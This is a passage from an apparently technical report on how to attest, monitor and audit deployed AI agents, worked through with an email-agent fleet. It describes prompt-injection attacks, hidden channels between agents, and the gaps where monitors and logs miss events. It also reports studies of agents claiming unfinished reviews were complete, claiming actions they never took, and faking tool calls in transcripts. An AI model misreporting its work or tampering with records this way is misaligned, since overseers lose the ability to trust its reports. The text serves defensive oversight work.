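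The evidence includes a hash of the policy that Omega enforces on each agent's tool calls and messages, which is useful for requirements such as R3 and R4. The researchers tested the enforcement by adding hostile instructions to the input of an agent that used the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. Without the policy, an average of 98% of the attacks succeeded, including sending private data to a stranger and buying an item twice. With the policy, none succeeded, although blocking altered money transfers depended on a user refusing to confirm the payment.

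The test used a policy written for each type of attack, with the harmful tool calls known in advance, so it did not cover attacks for which nobody had written a rule. The policy also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests with clean input, 71% with hostile input, and 81% with hostile input and the policy. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to respond.

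### How much a random sample finds

A company might try to save time by checking only some of its instances. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 email instances are misconfigured and the company checks 100 at random. The sample misses all five only if they are all among the 900 that the company doesn't check:

P(miss all five) = 900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59.

The chance of finding at least one misconfigured instance is therefore about 41%. The company would have to check 450 instances to raise it to 95%. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the whole fleet is clean, because a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing no misconfigured instances even if the fleet had 28.

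Repeated sampling works better. If the company draws a new sample of 100 every day and the same five instances remain misconfigured, it has a 97.5% chance of finding at least one within a week. The draws must be unpredictable, since an intruder who knew the schedule could restore the approved prompt just before a check.

A configuration check takes 39 milliseconds per instance, so there is little reason to check only a sample of instances. Sampling makes more sense for slow work, such as having a person read an instance's stored memory or a day of its emails.

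### Instances that nobody registered

Full checks and samples both cover only the instances on the company's list, and unlisted instances may also be running. An engineer might start an extra copy to investigate a complaint and forget to stop it. An update might leave an old instance running after the company removes it from the list. An intruder might start a copy with the approved model but different instructions. The verifier never requests evidence from these instances, so they never fail a check.

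The company can look for unknown instances in other records. A cloud bill might show an extra virtual machine, or a model provider's usage report might show more requests than the known instances made. Omega logs when each agent starts and stops, which gives a complete list of the agents on one platform if the platform's software is sound. An agent on another server would be missing from that log, and it would also be missing from the company's bills if someone else paid for the machine.

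It is easier to control what an unregistered instance can reach. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a program that starts without any passwords or keys and gets them only after it passes attestation. For the email agents, admission could work like this:

1. A new instance starts with no access to the mail server or order database. It generates a key pair inside its TEE.
2. It sends the verifier evidence that includes its public key, the nonce and the connection value.
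3. If the evidence passes, a credential service signs a certificate for that public key. The certificate names the instance and expires after a short time.
4. When the instance connects to the mail server or the database, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. Both services refuse everyone else.

The company now only has to make sure that nothing can get into the mail server or the database without a certificate, instead of finding every running copy. This is a much smaller problem because the company owns both systems. The 1,001st instance could still run and write text, but it couldn't read customers' orders or send email from the company's server. The credential service's records also list the instances that currently have access.

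This protects only what the company controls. An intruder's instance could still email customers through another provider if it had their addresses from an earlier theft.

Admission also makes the company dependent on its verifier and credential service. Flashbots had a similar worry about certificates from outside authorities, because if an authority failed while Flashbots was restarting every machine, its whole network could have stopped. If the email company's credential service failed during an update, all 1,000 instances could lose access together. Longer-lasting certificates would let instances keep their access during an outage, but would also let an instance keep its access for longer after its configuration changed.

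Van Lare recommends a version in which the verifier gives every approved instance the same secret, which the instances use to set up private connections. He argues that this makes diversion impossible because an impostor never receives the secret. That is true of a machine that cannot pass attestation, but a machine in the wrong building that runs the approved software would pass and receive the secret unless the verifier also checked which machine it was. The verifier must also encrypt the secret to a key inside the instance, so an attacker who had stolen that key could read the secret.

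### Shared credentials, copies and sub-agents

Admission works only if each credential belongs to one instance. A secret that all 1,000 instances share doesn't prove that its holder passed a check. If one instance leaked it, an unregistered copy would have the same access as the other 999, and the company could not block the copy without replacing the secret everywhere. Older credentials cause the same problem. If the database still accepts a password that developers put in a settings file two years ago, anyone who has the file can get in without attestation.

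Separate keys solve this only if nobody copies them. Operators often save a snapshot of a virtual machine's memory and disk so that they can restart it quickly. If someone takes a snapshot of instance 614 after it receives its certificate and restores the snapshot twice, both copies have the same private key and certificate, so the mail server cannot distinguish them. The server could refuse simultaneous connections that use the same certificate, but the copies could connect at different times.

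Generating a new key after each restore is better, but it can also fail. Sardar and colleagues warn that copying a machine may also copy the state of its random number generator, so that two copies generate the same "new" key. The evidence would not reveal this, because the hardware signs whatever value the software gives it without checking where the value came from. They also mention that some AMD Zen 5 processors have a fault that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. To reduce these risks, the company can take snapshots only before an instance has any keys, and give each restored copy new randomness from outside.

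Restoring a snapshot can also bring back old memory, so an instance might lose the record of a refund it has already made and issue the refund again. Omega guards against a similar problem in its stored memory by adding a number from a protected counter to each entry, which lets it detect when someone has replaced the latest record with an older one.

Sometimes the company will want to move an instance to another machine, for example before repairing a server. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a procedure in which the destination machine first proves its state to the source machine. For the email company, the source machine must also stop its own copy, or two instances will have the same identity.

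Sub-agents raise a different problem because they may differ from the agent that the verifier approved. Suppose instance 614 starts a helper with its own prompt and tools to investigate a missing parcel. If the helper uses instance 614's certificate, the database treats the helper's requests as coming from an approved instance, even though nobody has measured the helper's prompt.

The company could require each sub-agent to pass its own check and receive a narrower certificate, such as one that lets it read a single order and expires when the task ends. In Omega, each application declares its agents, models and permitted connections at the start. Omega's managing software then fetches the agents from a registry, measures them and blocks messages that the policy doesn't allow. This works for sub-agents that the developer planned for, but if an instance writes a new prompt for each sub-agent,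 there is no approved hash to compare that prompt with. The harness would then have to restrict the sub-agent's tools and access, whatever its prompt contained.

A sub-agent without a certificate can still act through its parent. If instance 614 sends every email that a sub-agent drafts, the sub-agent can contact customers without connecting to the mail server. An unregistered instance that can exchange messages with instance 614 could do the same. The harness should control which agents an instance accepts messages from and treat those messages as untrusted, like email from an unknown sender.

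## Keeping the evidence current while the agent runs

Suppose instance 614 passes its check at 9:00 and receives a certificate that lasts 24 hours. At 9:20 an engineer gives it a refund tool to help with a backlog. At 10:05 a customer persuades it to record in its memory that she is entitled to free delivery. At 11:30 another customer's email contains hostile instructions. The certificate remains valid throughout, although it is based on evidence collected at 9:00.

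A system has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap when it checks a condition and relies on the result later, when the condition may no longer hold. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) treats "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security flaws in programming agents. In one of its examples, a system checks the signature on an add-on package at installation and relies on that check at every later use. The monitor in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has a similar gap. It checks the configuration once, when a request first enters the simulated group of universities, and doesn't check the agents that the request reaches later.

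Measuring instance 614 again would reveal the refund tool. It could also show that the memory had changed, but the company has no approved hash to compare the memory with. It would not reveal the hostile email, because prompt injection does not change any measured component. The company therefore needs some combination of four remedies.

| Remedy | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-measuring at intervals | Finds a changed component at the next check | Actions before that check, and hostile text in the input |
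| Freezing | Stops components from changing during a session | Memory, emails and anything else that has to change |
| Checking each action | Blocks or detects a forbidden action, whatever caused it | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| Keeping a signed log | Lets someone reconstruct events afterwards | Events that never reached the log |

### What an instance can do between two checks

Suppose the verifier re-measures an instance every *T* seconds and the instance makes *r* tool calls a second. If a change to the instance is equally likely at any moment, the next check comes *T*/2 seconds later on average, so the instance makes an average of *rT*/2 calls before the verifier can detect the change. With a check every 60 seconds and two calls a second, that is 60 calls on average and almost 120 in the worst case. Reducing the average to one call would require a check every second.

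The hardware may not allow that. At the speed Flashbots measured, checking 500 instances on one host takes about 20 seconds. Even with continuous checking, each instance would make an average of about 20 calls between a change and its next check.

A new signature on old measurements doesn't show the agent's current state. Rehashing a large model's weights can take minutes, so it would be sensible to re-measure only the prompt, the tool list and the filter's settings every minute, and to protect the weights in other ways.

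Temporary changes are harder to detect. If an intruder replaces the system prompt for 15 seconds and then restores it, a check every 60 seconds has only a 25% chance of detecting the change. The company could reduce this problem with the kind of register used in measured boot. The harness would add a hash of each new prompt to the register before using the prompt, so the next piece of evidence would show that a change had occurred, unless the intruder changed the prompt without going through that part of the harness.

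The verifier can't inspect some components. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) notes that outsiders may be unable to inspect a hosted agent's configuration, its permissions or the index it searches for documents. It also warns against assuming that an AI agent can check reliably, since changes to its own model or tools can affect it too. Ordinary code that compares hashes doesn't have this weakness, so the company should use it wherever there is a hash to compare.

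### What the company can freeze

If nothing can alter a component during a session, the measurement from the start of the session stays correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends storing files where the agent can read but not change them. It also recommends a self-test at start-up, followed by a signed record of the policy's hash, the tool list and the model's sampling settings. For the email agents, the weights, system prompt, tools and filter could all be read-only. To add the refund tool at 9:20, the engineer would then have to start a new instance, which would have to pass its own check.

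Freezing the files slows repairs, because if the company discovers a dangerous mistake in the prompt, it has to restart every instance instead of editing a file. Freezing also protects only against changes made through the file system. An intruder who controls the operating system can alter a program in memory after it has loaded from a read-only file.

An agent's memory has to change to be useful, but the company can control how it changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers validate information before an agent writes it to long-term memory. At 10:05, for example, the harness could have refused to store a claim about free delivery that the order database did not confirm. The paper also recommends that developers save earlier versions of the memory so that operators can restore them, and that drift detection run independently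 of the agent.

A stricter option is to end each session after one customer's request and start the next with empty memory. A hostile instruction would then last for only one conversation. The agents would no longer remember a customer's earlier complaints, although the harness could supply those from the database. The 11:30 email could still affect the conversation it arrives in, so the company also has to check what the instance does.

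### AEGIS and behavioural attestation

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Jie Li and colleagues describe AEGIS, a system whose signed evidence is about an agent's actions instead of its components. They call this method behavioural attestation. They designed AEGIS for clusters where many scientists share storage and processors, and where an agent runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. An attacker might hide instructions in the header of an astronomy image, which the agent would then follow, sending private data out through its normal encrypted connection to its model. The agent's login would be genuine, and its permissions would allow every step.

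AEGIS works as follows.

1. Someone writes a constraint profile for the agent's job. The profile lists the files the agent may read or change, the network addresses it may contact and the tools it may run. It also limits the job's running time, memory use and volume of data, and sets rules for sharing data with other projects and agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
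2. A collector on each machine watches the agent's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It observes six kinds: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network address, sending data, and starting a program.
3. Every second, the collector signs a bundle that contains a log of what the agent accessed, the amounts of data, and a hash of the state of the agent's process.
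4. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert about a hidden channel between them. It sends unpredictable challenges to the collectors so that they can't delay their reports.
5. The verifier gives one of five verdicts. "Compliant" needs no response, and the other four trigger increasingly severe ones.

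| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against the full AEGIS system on one 256-core server. The first three planted instructions in shared data files, in a temporary folder that several users' jobs could read, and in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent placed data in a shared location and a second agent sent it out. AEGIS detected each kind of attack in all three trials, in the first bundle after the attack began.

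The delay depends almost entirely on how often the collector reports.

| Reporting interval | Median time to detection | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.44% |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.0039% |

Detection took half the reporting interval because the researchers launched every attack midway through one. An attack launched just after a report would go unnoticed for almost the whole interval. After detection, the scheduler needs more time to stop the job.

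Each attack sent out some data before AEGIS detected it, with medians between 50 and 519 bytes. The amounts were small because the test attacks sent little data, but 50 bytes is enough to hold a password.

The collector slowed programs that only opened or read files by 24 to 28%, but typical jobs also do other work. In a separate controlled study, the overhead for mixed work was about 1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500, though the researchers treat these figures as trends, not as measurements of a deployed system.

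### How far the AEGIS results go

Three trials of the same scripted attack are weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle a different attack. The controlled study is more informative because the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. Without a database of known attack phrases, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. It also missed one attack when they removed the limits on data volume, the rules on sensitive files or the comparison between agents. A profile that only restricted file locations caught none.

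The results show that each mechanism contributes, but detecting each attack seems to have depended on a check suited to it, so a fifth kind of attack might get through. The dependence on known phrases is awkward because an attacker can reword them, and the system's designers present permitted behaviour as the main defence. In the live tests, however, rules on sensitive files and outgoing data caught the compromised tool. The researchers say that the checks overlap more in the deployed system.

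Four simpler defences did worse on the same recorded attacks. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. A monitor that analysed each agent separately detected none.

To test for false alarms, the researchers ran six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total, and AEGIS raised no alerts. This sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If each action had an independent probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)⁴², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.07. If the email agents took 50,000 actions a day, that rate would produce 3,500 false alarms a day, some of which might suspend instances that were working properly. The actions within one workflow are probably not independent, and if each workflow counted as a single trial, the same calculation would allow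 up to 39% of workflows to cause an alarm. Li and colleagues say only that they observed no false alarms in this set.

They also state several limits. AEGIS does not count an action as a violation if the profile doesn't cover it, so a person still has to review the profile when much is at stake. AEGIS detects a forbidden action only after the agent has taken it. The collector's evidence is reliable only if the machine's kernel, the collector and the scheduler are sound, and anyone who controls the kernel could falsify the evidence. The company could reduce this risk by running the kernel and collector in a trusted execution environment and attesting them as it does the harness.

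For the email agents, system calls would be good evidence about R4, since they include every network connection, but poor evidence about R6. The collector could record that instance 614 sent 4,000 bytes to the approved mail server, but not whether the email was a delivery update or a false promise of a refund. A volume limit might catch an instance that mailed out the whole customer list, but probably not one that sent a single stranger's address.

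### Requiring evidence for a single action

Unlike AEGIS, a monitor in the harness can block an action before it happens. But it can check only what passes through the harness. If instance 614 requests an £80 refund for a lost parcel, the harness can check that the tool is on the list and that £80 is below the limit. It can't check whether the parcel is really lost, because the courier has that information.

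Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that independent systems sign the facts that a high-risk action depends on. He bases this on how institutions treat doctors. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. The agent can likewise plan freely, but it cannot carry out a high-risk action by itself.

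One of his examples is an agent that has finished a piece of software and wants to put it into live use.

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central hub replies with a random identifier for this one action and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks three systems for signed statements. The testing system confirms that the tests passed and how much of the code they covered. The review system reports how many people approved the change and whether any comments remain unresolved. The security scanner reports known weaknesses. Each system signs its facts together with the identifier and an expiry time.
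3. The hub checks every signature, confirms that the identifiers match and that nothing has expired, and refuses if a statement is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two people must have approved, no comments may remain open, and the scan must have found no critical or high-severity weaknesses.
5. If the rule is satisfied, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a permission that covers only that action. It records the decision and the evidence in a log.

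The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't hold the other systems' signing keys. It can't reuse last week's test result either, because that result has a different identifier. For a refund, the email company could require a signed statement from the courier that the parcel is lost, and another from the payment service that the customer paid. A hostile email might cause the model to treat a parcel as lost, but it could not make the courier's system sign the statement.

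This works only if the hub ties the identifier to one version of the code. The signed test result in the example does not contain a hash of the code, so an agent could otherwise have one version tested and run another.

The time-of-check gap becomes shorter but does not disappear. A licence might lapse a minute after the licensing system signs its statement. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore recommends short expiry times for facts that can change abruptly, or another check immediately before the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) includes this second check. Its broker receives a certificate issued at *t₁* and, before acting on it at *t₂*, checks whether the relevant state has changed, for example because another program altered the firewall's rules. A system that both holds the fact and performs the action can remove the gap by checking and acting in a single step. A payment service, for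 example, could check that a customer has not yet had a refund and issue one in the same database transaction.

Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub verifies who signed a statement, not whether it is true, so a compromised courier system could declare every parcel lost. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted actions, such as many small refunds to the same accomplice. Each action needs several outside systems to respond, which makes the method too slow and expensive for routine actions. The email company might reserve it for refunds and changes of address, and leave ordinary replies to the harness. Salfeld-Nebgen supports the proposal with worked examples and a trial program, but there are no measurements yet of how it performs.

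### TRACE and Agent Manifest

A supervisor may also want a record of a run that other organisations can check later. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard format for such records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and introduced it in June 2026. The project page, *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for a payments agent.

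| Part of the record | Contents of the sample |
|---|---|
| Agent | A name for the agent, and a public key |
| Model | The provider, name and version, and a hash of the weights |
| Hardware | The type of trusted environment and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version, and whether the system was enforcing them |
| Data | A label, here "confidential" |
| Tools | A hash of the transcript of tool calls, and the number of calls, here three |
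| Build | Where the software came from, and its hash |
| Verdict | A verifier's result, and the policy it applied |
| Public log | A link to the record's entry in a log that allows additions only |

Most of these parts already have standards, including the IETF's for evidence and verdicts. TRACE puts them into one signed object, so an intruder can't combine a good hardware measurement from one run with a policy from another.

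The sample also shows how much the parts of a record can differ in strength. Its model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights customers do not have, so a hash of those weights would have to come from Anthropic. The record includes an issue time but no expiry time, so the relying party must decide how old a record it will accept. The sample's issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, a year before the date in its link to the public log. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a verifier should compare these times in real records.

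Agent Manifest, a related project from OPAQUE, describes an agent at the point of approval. *Agent Manifest SDK* lists ten things that one signed document can cover:

- the system prompt, the policy, the tool descriptions and the model;
- the documents the agent searches, and an approved state of its memory;
- the record of its decisions, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task to it;
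- the origin of its software, and any approvals by people.

The approved memory state must be reapproved after a set time, which partly addresses the problem of memory that changes every day. For a model behind another company's API, the document contains only the version name.

The project promises proof of "whether any of that changed between approval and execution". The manifest can support such a proof only if something measures the agent again at execution and compares the results. In the project's example, the manifest expires after 90 days. An agent instance making two tool calls a second would make more than 15 million in that time, so the expiry date can't replace repeated checks. The project also grades hardware protection by level. Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines reach level 2, and only OPAQUE's own product reaches level 3. A relying party should ask what level 3 adds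 before requiring it.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it had taken over TRACE and would govern it independently of any vendor. Its announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this, then corrected its article after learning that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reported in October that version 0.2 of TRACE was still a draft awaiting ratification. Agent Manifest's developers say they are submitting it separately to the Agentic AI Foundation, another body under the Linux Foundation.

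According to the Linux Foundation, developers downloaded TRACE's software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. Automated build systems can download a package many times a day, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use it. AMD and Intel, which support the standard, also make the hardware it relies on. Their support makes adoption more likely, but it isn't independent evidence that the records are sound.

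### What a signed log can leave out

A TRACE record contains a hash of the tool transcript, so someone who later receives the transcript can check that nobody has altered it since the system made the record. The hash still matches if a call never entered the transcript. The record by itself therefore supports a narrower claim than that of OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who said that with general adoption of TRACE people could prove what AI agents "actually did". *Agentic process evidence* notes more generally that a valid signature shows neither that a record includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true.

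Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* describes how events can be missing from a log that nobody has tampered with. He built AgentTrace, a tool that records what agents do. The recorder may start after the session has begun. The agent may start a second program that the recorder doesn't follow, or a network request may bypass the proxy that the recorder watches. The resulting timeline still has a beginning and an end and looks complete.

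Many logs use a hash chain like the one for stored memory. The chain reveals an edit in the middle, but not always a missing end. If an intruder deletes the last ten entries, the rest still form a valid chain. The company can detect the deletion if the harness sends the newest hash to another system every few seconds. A draft IETF standard requires omissions to be detectable. It also requires a party other than the operator to keep the records, because an operator can alter logs it controls.

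The best way to find omissions is to compare records that different parties made independently. Suppose instance 614's log contains 212 emails for the day, but the mail server recorded 214 from the same certificate. The comparison reveals what the log alone could not, that two emails bypassed the logged path and possibly the filter that R5 requires. This works for R5 because the company runs the mail server, but it would be harder for an agent that writes to many outside services.

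*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes certifying a run only if every step was authorised, nobody has altered the history, and the record contains enough to reconstruct the run. Reconstruction can expose some omissions. If the recorded steps do not produce the order database's actual contents, something else must have changed the database.

A complete and accurate log may still mislead readers about what the agent achieved. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit gives the example of an agent that calls a web service and receives a success code with out-of-date data. The log records that the system allowed and executed the action, but the agent did not achieve its goal. Microsoft says it is developing checks on the state of the world after an action. For the email agents, the equivalent would be to ask the payment service whether a refund had arrived, rather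 than rely on the log entry that the instance requested one.

Some records also include the model's written reasoning. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format that can hold messages, tool calls, system events and this reasoning. A supervisor can check a recorded tool call against the records of the server that received it, but has no second record for checking the reasoning. The signature shows only that the system recorded the text, not that the text explains why the agent acted.

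## What an agent's account of itself is worth

A supervisor can also ask an instance about itself. Suppose it asks instance 614 whether the outgoing filter is on, whether it checked the customer's address before the last refund, and what it is trying to achieve. The model has different information available for each of these self-reports, so each deserves a different amount of trust.

| Subject | Example | What the model can consult | What else the supervisor can check |
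|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Is the filter on? | Its prompt, and anything a tool returns | Attestation evidence, or a test message sent through the filter |
| Actions | Did you check the address? | The tool calls and results in its context | The harness's log and other servers' records |
| Inner state | What are you aiming at? | Its own internal activity, to a limited and disputed extent | Mostly its behaviour in tests |

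### Reports about surroundings

The filter acts on a reply after the model has written it, so removing the filter doesn't change the model's input. The model's only evidence about the filter is its prompt, unless it can check with a tool or the harness returns an error message when the filter blocks something. If the prompt includes a statement that all messages pass through a filter, the model will probably repeat it whether or not it is true.

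Models depend on their prompts even for their own names. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini accepted a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. It went back to calling itself Gemini only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the prompt instructed it to *pretend* to be Qwen, one sentence was enough to end the pretence. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that several models often gave confused answers when asked which model they were through an API with no system prompt. In the companies' own web interfaces, the system prompt supplies the name. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with adversarial questions, and those that named the wrong developer mostly named a well-known one, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

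These studies concern identity, not filters or permissions. But while a model may at least have learned its name in training, it can't have learned from training whether a particular server has a working filter today.

Bayes' theorem shows how much an answer is worth. The probability that the filter is missing, given that the instance answers "on", is

P(missing | "on") = P("on" | missing) P(missing) / [P("on" | missing) P(missing) + P("on" | present) P(present)].

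Suppose 10 of the 1,000 email instances lack the filter. If every instance repeats its prompt, all 1,000 answer "on". An instance that gives this answer still has a 1% chance of lacking the filter, so the supervisor has learned nothing from the answers.

Now suppose each instance has a tool that submits a message the filter should block and reports whether it was blocked. This probe is right 95% of the time, whether or not the filter is there. On average, 0.5 of the 10 faulty instances and 940.5 of the 990 sound ones answer "on". The chance that an instance answering "on" lacks the filter is now 0.5/941, or about 0.05%.

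An "off" answer is less conclusive. About 9.5 faulty instances and 49.5 sound ones would give it, so only 16% of the instances that answer "off" would lack the filter. If a second probe with independent errors also returned "off", the figure would rise to 78%. The supervisor should therefore repeat the probe before it suspends anything.

All of this improvement comes from the probe, and the model that passes on the result can only reduce it. If one instance in five skipped the probe and answered from its prompt instead, an "on" answer would leave a 0.25% chance that the filter was missing, about five times higher than if every instance ran the probe. The harness should run the probe itself and send the result directly to the supervisor.

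The 95% figure also holds only if the faults are accidental. An intruder who removes the filter can make the affected instances answer "on" every time, which would bring the chance back down to about 1%.

### Reports about actions

A model is better placed to report what it has done, because the harness puts each tool call and its result into the model's context. Its reports are still often wrong. In 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

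*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings and tests twelve newer models. The researchers gave agents five jobs reviewing sets of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service for security flaws. The files in each job fitted within every model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain the scope of its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools contained even one line found only in that file. They ran each job 20 times per model, though Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs.

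| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, through either a false claim or silence. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

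By the same calculation as for the filter, a claim of completeness was weak evidence. Before reading the report, a supervisor would put the chance of skipped files at 68%. Even if all 366 complete runs claimed to be complete, 409 of the 775 claims would be false, so reading the claim would lower that chance only to 53%.

The false claims also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to skipping files missed even more, 77%, but their users had been told that the review was incomplete.

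Neither sub-agents nor training reliably solved the problem. Requiring agents to use sub-agents increased the number of files they covered, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. OpenAI had responded to the o3 findings by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The study had no untrained version for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the problem.

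These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. They should not be applied to an agent that answers emails.

The figure is lower in ordinary use but still substantial. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that programming agents had written for real developers. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and two or more in 23%.

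They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for was still missing.

Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions taken. Some omission is unavoidable, because a complete report would be as long as the log. But if instance 614's daily summary doesn't mention a refund, the supervisor can't conclude that there wasn't one.

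Agents also make mistakes when reporting their progress during a task. The agents in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) had to report their current stage at set points, but sometimes made a tool call instead or gave the wrong stage. Most of them also failed to stop reporting after the task had ended in 90 to 100% of cases. A harness can send a regular status signal with a few lines of code, so there is little reason to ask the model for one.

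A supervisor might ask about an agent's habits instead, for example whether it owns up to its mistakes. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares 14 models' answers to such questions with their behaviour. In 96% of answers, the models said they openly admit errors when they correct them, but they did so in only 23% of the cases observed. They had been told to describe their typical behaviour, not the ideal. The models also gave some unflattering answers, often reporting that they did not visibly check their results.

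### Checking a report against the record

Self-reports about actions are still useful if something compares them with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It splits the report into claims and looks for support for each one in the record of the work. They compared the detector with the same model given the same material and a single request to find unfaithful claims.

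| Method | Share of bad claims found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' detector | 87% | 91% |
| The same model with a simple request | 60% | 79% |

The results imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were bad. Only about 3% of the claims that the detector passed were bad, which is a considerable improvement for a supervisor with hundreds of reports to read.

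Some false alarms occurred because the detector was strict. One agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file, as that command normally does, and the detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The test left out claims that the log could neither confirm nor refute, but a supervisor will encounter them.

The comparison also fails if the agent can write to the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Agents in the incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The detector therefore needs a record that the model can't edit.

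For the email agents, a useful report would name things that the supervisor can look up, such as "I checked the address in order 4471 before issuing the refund," which points to one entry in the database's log. "I followed the refund procedure carefully" is less useful because it doesn't identify anything the supervisor could look up.

### Reports about inner states

No log records a model's goals. The closest substitute is its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text, but researchers can only partly interpret these. That makes it hard to test whether a model describes its own state correctly, because nobody has the right answer to compare its description with.

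Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models, with a method called concept injection:

1. He recorded the activations when the model read a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference *v* roughly represents the concept.
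2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model processed the question, he changed its activations at one layer from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept, and if the report came before the model had used the word.

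Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

The model did much worse without the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. A supervisor who doesn't already know what is wrong would have to ask a similarly general question.

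Replications have confirmed that models can detect injections but cast doubt on whether they can identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and Llama in 32%, again with no false reports when nothing had been injected. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The researchers conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, so they guess.

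Part of the effect may also come from a tendency to answer "yes" to strange questions. At one of the best settings for detecting injections, Qwen agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

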